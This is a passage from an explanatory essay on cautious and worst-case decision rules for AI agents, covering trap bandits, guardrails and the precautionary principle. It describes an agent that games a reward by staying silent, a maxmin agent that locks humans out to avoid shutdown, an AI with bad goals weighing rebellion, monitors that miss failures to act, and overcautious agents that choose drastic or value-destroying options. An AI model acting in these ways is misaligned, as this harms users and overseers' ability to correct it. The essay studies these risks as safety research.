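The paper states no break-even point, but we can work one out from its figures. The highest regrets, 40 in safe worlds and 960 in risky ones, fit 100 pulls at 0.4 and 9.6 each. A regret of 9.6 per pull implies that the better arm has a 1% chance of catastrophe, because its average reward is then 0.7 − 10 = −9.3, compared with 0.3 for the other arm. Avoiding the better arm therefore costs 0.4 per pull in a safe world and saves 9.6 in a risky one. If α is the share of risky worlds, caution pays when

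$$9.6\,\alpha > 0.4\,(1-\alpha) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \alpha > 0.04$$

So caution is worthwhile if more than about 4% of worlds are risky. At 1%, the cautious agent loses about 39 per run on average and the bold one about 6. Their median losses, 39.6 and 0.4, differ by a factor of about a hundred because medians don't reflect the rare risky worlds.

Nothing in this experiment is irreversible. After a catastrophe, both arms are still available, and the Bayesian knows that the world is risky and can stop. If we allow for this, the break-even share rises to about 6% for 100 pulls and 29% for 1,000, because more pulls give the agent more time to use what it has learned. An agent destroyed by the first catastrophe could not use what it had learned.

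The wrong prior was also extreme. A Bayesian who expected 5% of worlds to be risky, still far below the true share of 99%, would have avoided the better arm too. The infra-Bayesian agent was cautious because its designers put safe and risky worlds into one credal set. If they had used two separate laws and given the risky one a weight of 1%, the agent would have pulled the better arm, as the Bayesian with the wrong prior did.

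### Why caution might protect people

A designer who knew that a risk was below 4% would not need a worst-case rule. The case for caution is that designers often don't know this, especially about events that have never happened. Small risks also add up when an agent acts many times.

The agent's goal may be wrong as well as its beliefs. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) starts from earlier results suggesting that if a reward differs even slightly from what designers want, behaviour that earns nearly the maximum reward is likely to be bad. Developers of language models usually guard against this by penalising a model for straying from a base model, which only predicts what people would write.

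In one experiment, an agent taught a student played by a language model, and its reward was higher when the student's replies sounded more positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. The experiment limited how far the agent could depart from the base model. Under the looser of two limits, the agent learned to say nothing, so the student said nothing either. An automated judge preferred the base model's teaching to the agent's in 89% of comparisons.

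The budget failed because the base model is uncertain about what a person would never do, so it gives every simple behaviour some probability. Even under the smaller budget, an agent can settle on behaviour that the base model would produce in only one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues prove that an ideal Bayesian predictor has the same weakness in unfamiliar situations, however much data it has.

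One proposal is to replace the base model with a pessimistic one. Suppose three plausible models of a trusted teacher give these probabilities for the next step.

| Next step | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Pessimistic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the student | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Ask a question | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Say nothing | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

The pessimistic model takes the lowest probability in each row. These add up to 0.79, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.21. It never chooses to say nothing, because model 3 gives that a probability of 0. If the true model of the teacher is on the list and the set of plausible models is wide enough, an agent kept close to the pessimistic model will, with high probability, never do anything the teacher would never do. The chance of asking for help tends to zero over time. The guarantee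 holds even if the reward is wrong, which makes it the best argument here for pessimism as a protection. But nobody knows how to compute such a model efficiently.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply worst-case reasoning to a guardrail, a separate check that can block an agent's actions. They assume that one of the guardrail's theories of the world is correct, although nobody knows which. If even the highest estimate of the chance of harm across these theories is below the limit, the true chance is below it too. Because the guardrail drops theories that have become too improbable, this guarantee holds with a chosen probability rather than with certainty.

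They tested the guardrail on a ten-armed bandit that explodes, ending the episode, if a reward exceeds a threshold, so high rewards are dangerous, much as a company's profits can conflict with safety. The results depended strongly on how improbable a theory had to be before the guardrail dropped it. When the guardrail kept nearly all theories, it blocked almost every action, which led to few explosions but little reward, and when it kept very few, explosions were frequent. In between, it did about as well as a simpler guardrail that averages over the theories, which prevented all explosions if its limit was strict enough.

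The averaging guardrail had the correct prior in this test, as did the Bayesian agent that matched the infra-Bayesian agent in the trap bandit. Neither experiment therefore shows that relying on the worst case helps when the prior is right. The value of this caution as a protection depends on how likely the prior is to be badly wrong.

By 2026, some of the same researchers were designing cautious systems without an explicit worst case. The Golden Handcuffs agent was an ordinary Bayesian agent with little to gain from trying anything new. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained only to predict, with no reward for what its predictions bring about. A guardrail withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the estimated odds of harm by more than a conservative limit. The guardrail uses the system's overall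 estimate of harm rather than the estimate from the most alarming plausible theory.

### Whose worst case is it?

People define what counts as harm for these guardrails, whereas a maxmin agent avoids whatever is worst for its own reward, and the two may differ. Suppose that bystanders bear the loss of 1,000 in the trap bandit and it doesn't enter the agent's reward. The better arm then yields 0.7 in the worst case, so the infra-Bayesian agent always pulls it. In a risky world, it causes one catastrophe per 100 pulls on average and never learns to stop. Similarly, a maxmin version of the silent teacher would have no reason to speak if silence guaranteed a reward of 0.5 and speaking could yield less.

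*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that expects a dissatisfied user to leave. Nothing that happens after the user leaves matters to the assistant, but a highly disruptive answer could harm the user long after the conversation ends. Such an assistant could be very careful not to lose the user but take too little care over what happens to them afterwards.

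Caution about its own reward can even lead an agent to act against people. Suppose it earns 0.9 if people leave it running and 0 if they switch it off, but it can lock them out and earn 0.5 for certain. A Bayesian agent lets them keep control as long as it puts the chance of being switched off below 44%. A maxmin agent that sets no upper limit on that chance locks them out, because its worst case is then a reward of 0.

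The same kind of caution could protect people if rebellion were the risky option. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* that an AI system with bad goals might prefer a deal with humans to a rebellion if it disliked risking its resources. Suppose a rebellion brings either 100 units of resources or none, with equal probability, while a deal brings 20 for certain. An agent that maximises its average resources rebels. An agent with the utility function 1 − e^(−x/20), where x is its resources, values the rebellion at 0.50 and the deal at 0.63, so it takes the deal.

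Dhoot and colleagues trained language models to have preferences of this kind by giving them a written description of a risk-averse character. The models did about as well on a test of risk aversion as models trained directly on it, although they had never seen the test's format. This makes the idea more practical, but the protection still works only if the agent trusts the deal and a rebellion could fail, because risk aversion would give an agent that was sure to win no reason to hold back.

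### When doing nothing is dangerous

Even an agent whose reward matches what people want may act drastically if inaction has the worst possible outcome. Suppose a system manages a cattle herd in which one animal may have a deadly disease.

| Option | Reward if there is no disease | Reward if there is | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Isolate the animal | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
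| Kill the whole herd | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

With no cap on the chance of disease, the maxmin agent's caution leads it to kill the herd, the most destructive and least reversible of the three options. A Bayesian would kill the herd only if the chance of disease were above 83%, and a minimax-regret agent would isolate the animal. The maxmin agent would also isolate it if its law capped the chance of disease at 50%, because isolation would then be worth at least 0.6.

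If the disease might already have spread so far that killing the herd would also be worth 0 in the worst case, all three options would tie, as they did for the agent threatened by a meteor.

A guardrail that can only block actions doesn't take drastic steps, but it relies on inaction being safe. Bengio and colleagues say their 2026 framework assumes that withholding a prediction is the conservative choice. They say cases where withholding one carries risk need separate analysis. Their safety bound compares the system with one that never releases a prediction. If a town without flood forecasts has a 50% chance of a deadly flood, a system that keeps the chance close to 50% satisfies the bound, even if better forecasts could have reduced it to 5%.

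*Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) raises a related concern about the programs that developers now use to monitor AI agents. These programs look for actions that break a safety requirement, such as sending a secret key to an outside service, so they may miss an agent's failure to do something it was obliged to do.

### What if users prefer a bolder system?

Caution protects people only while they use the cautious system. In 100 pulls of the trap bandit in a safe world, an agent that avoids the better arm earns about 30, while one that pulls it earns about 70. Even in a risky world, the agent that pulls it has a 37% chance of getting through 100 pulls without a catastrophe. Users who saw that happen would see it earn over twice as much as the cautious agent, and they might reasonably conclude that the caution was pointless.

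A more cautious design can therefore lead to more disasters. Suppose a bold system has a 5% chance of causing one. A very cautious design has a 0.1% chance, but half of its users switch to the bold system. A moderately cautious design has a 1% chance and keeps 90% of its users. The average risk is then about 2.6% with the very cautious design and 1.4% with the moderate one.

The designers of cautious agents acknowledge that caution reduces capability. Cohen and colleagues write that their proposal has "no roadmap to A+ performance", though they expect it to allow performance somewhat above human level. Limiting overcaution is the first open problem Bengio and colleagues list for their 2024 guardrail, and they suggest that a mentor could help by showing the agent harmless behaviour.

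The argument from replacement needs care, because any developer could use it to excuse taking risks. It holds only if a bolder system is available and users can easily switch to it. If a regulator required the same caution of every system, users would have no bolder system to switch to.

### The precautionary principle

Lawyers and philosophers have had a similar debate about the precautionary principle. The Wingspread Declaration of 1998 goes further than the Rio Declaration by putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity that might do harm.

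In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) rejects such strong versions because they give no direction. Regulating a risk usually creates other risks, and so does leaving it alone, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids everything, including inaction. For example, keeping a new drug off the market protects patients from side effects but leaves others to die of the disease it treats. Sunstein thinks the principle seems useful because people notice only some of the risks. They feel losses more than missed gains and tend to trust nature more than new technology.

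This objection applies to the maxmin rule only when worst cases tie, because the rule compares options, whereas the strong principle forbids each one separately. In the herd example, the maxmin rule did select an option, but the problem was that it selected the most drastic one.

Martin Peterson raised a different objection in 2006. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) discusses Peterson's proof that two precise versions of the principle conflict with other reasonable requirements. The first version requires choosing the option with the lower chance of catastrophe, and it rules out neither option if the chances are equal.

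| Option | Catastrophe | Poor result | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1% | 60% | 39% |
| Y | 1% | 39% | 60% |

The principle allows either option, but Y is clearly better. Peterson's second version has no rule for equal chances, so an obvious repair is to use other considerations to break ties. But if we must always prefer the option with the lower chance of catastrophe, we have to reject Y as soon as its chance rises to 1.0001%, however many more good results it brings.

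Another philosopher, Boyer-Kassem, objected that Peterson's proof assumes we can compare the value of any two outcomes, which is often impossible in the cases where people invoke the principle. Stewart proves that the conflict remains without this assumption, even if we also can't compare some probabilities. His examples of hard comparisons include whether slowing AI research would help prevent human extinction or delay large improvements in millions of lives.

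The maxmin rule with a credal set avoids Peterson's problem when the set limits the probabilities. It chooses Y at 1% and still chooses it at 1.0001%, because a small change in the chance of catastrophe changes the value only slightly. Without these limits, X and Y tie.

### Restricted versions of the principle

Defenders of the precautionary principle have replied by limiting when it applies. Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) recommends a worst-case rule only if reliable probabilities are unavailable, the other options could have unacceptable results, and people care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. The possible outcomes must also be realistic. Hopster notes that scholars on both sides accept this restriction, and proposes using the principle only where cost-benefit analysis gives no answer.

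Gardiner's conditions rule out killing the herd, because the owner cares a lot about the difference between 0.4 and 0.9. They would allow an agent to refuse the one-door gamble if the safe reward were 0.95, but probably not if it were 0.4. The Golden Handcuffs agent meets the condition about gains by design.

In work from 2013 and 2014, Daniel Steel answers Sunstein's paralysis objection by requiring consistency, meaning that the standard of evidence that justifies a precaution must not also justify forbidding it. If suspicion of harm is enough to ban a drug, then suspicion that the ban would cause deaths is enough to forbid the ban. Requiring a scientifically plausible mechanism for the harm may rule out one of these two arguments. It also excludes far-fetched catastrophes, but somebody still has to decide what is plausible, just as a designer has to decide what a law should allow.

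Precaution can also be restricted to choices where one option is well understood and the other is open to surprises that are mostly bad. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) reports that Grant and Quiggin defended precaution for such choices in 2013. Counting only the known risks makes the second option look better than it is. For example, suppose its known effects make it better by 0.05, but it has a 10% chance of a surprise that lowers its value by 0.6. The possible surprise lowers its average value by 0.06, so the familiar option is better by 0.01. This argument doesn't apply to the herd, where inaction is just as open to bad surprises as action.

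Sunstein later accepted a limited rule, the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, for the worst risks when nobody can assign them probabilities. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this rule would justify regulating AI even without conclusive evidence that it threatens human survival. The argument is reasonable if the worst result of regulation is tolerable. If regulation might itself lead to a catastrophe, the rule faces the same objection that Sunstein made against the stronger principle.

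*There is no core to precaution* argues that Gardiner's principle doesn't capture our intuitions even about the central environmental cases, and that no single rule can.

### When is caution worth its cost?

The trap bandit's break-even calculation works for any choice between a cautious and a bold option with one good case and one bad case. If caution gives up G in the good case and saves L in the bad one, it pays when the chance of the bad case is above

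$$\frac{G}{G+L}$$

The table applies this to the maxmin choice in four examples.

| Maxmin choice | Given up in the good case | Saved in the bad case | Caution pays if the chance of the bad case is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the better arm (per pull) | 0.4 | 9.6 | 4% |
| Decline to open the single door | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Give every patient treatment A | 0.4 | 0.2 | 67% |
| Kill the herd instead of isolating the animal | 0.5 | 0.1 | 83% |

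The maxmin rule makes the cautious choice in all four cases because it doesn't account for how much the agent gives up. A designer who can't say exactly how likely the bad case is may still be able to say whether its probability is above 4% or below 83%. Avoiding the better arm is therefore easy to defend with weak evidence of danger, but the other three cautious choices need good evidence that the bad case is likely.

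Both amounts should include the effects on people, whether or not the agent's reward includes them. If each catastrophe in the trap bandit caused a loss of 100,000 once we counted the harm to bystanders, the threshold would fall from 4% to 0.04%. But the agent would still pull the dangerous arm if its reward left out that harm.
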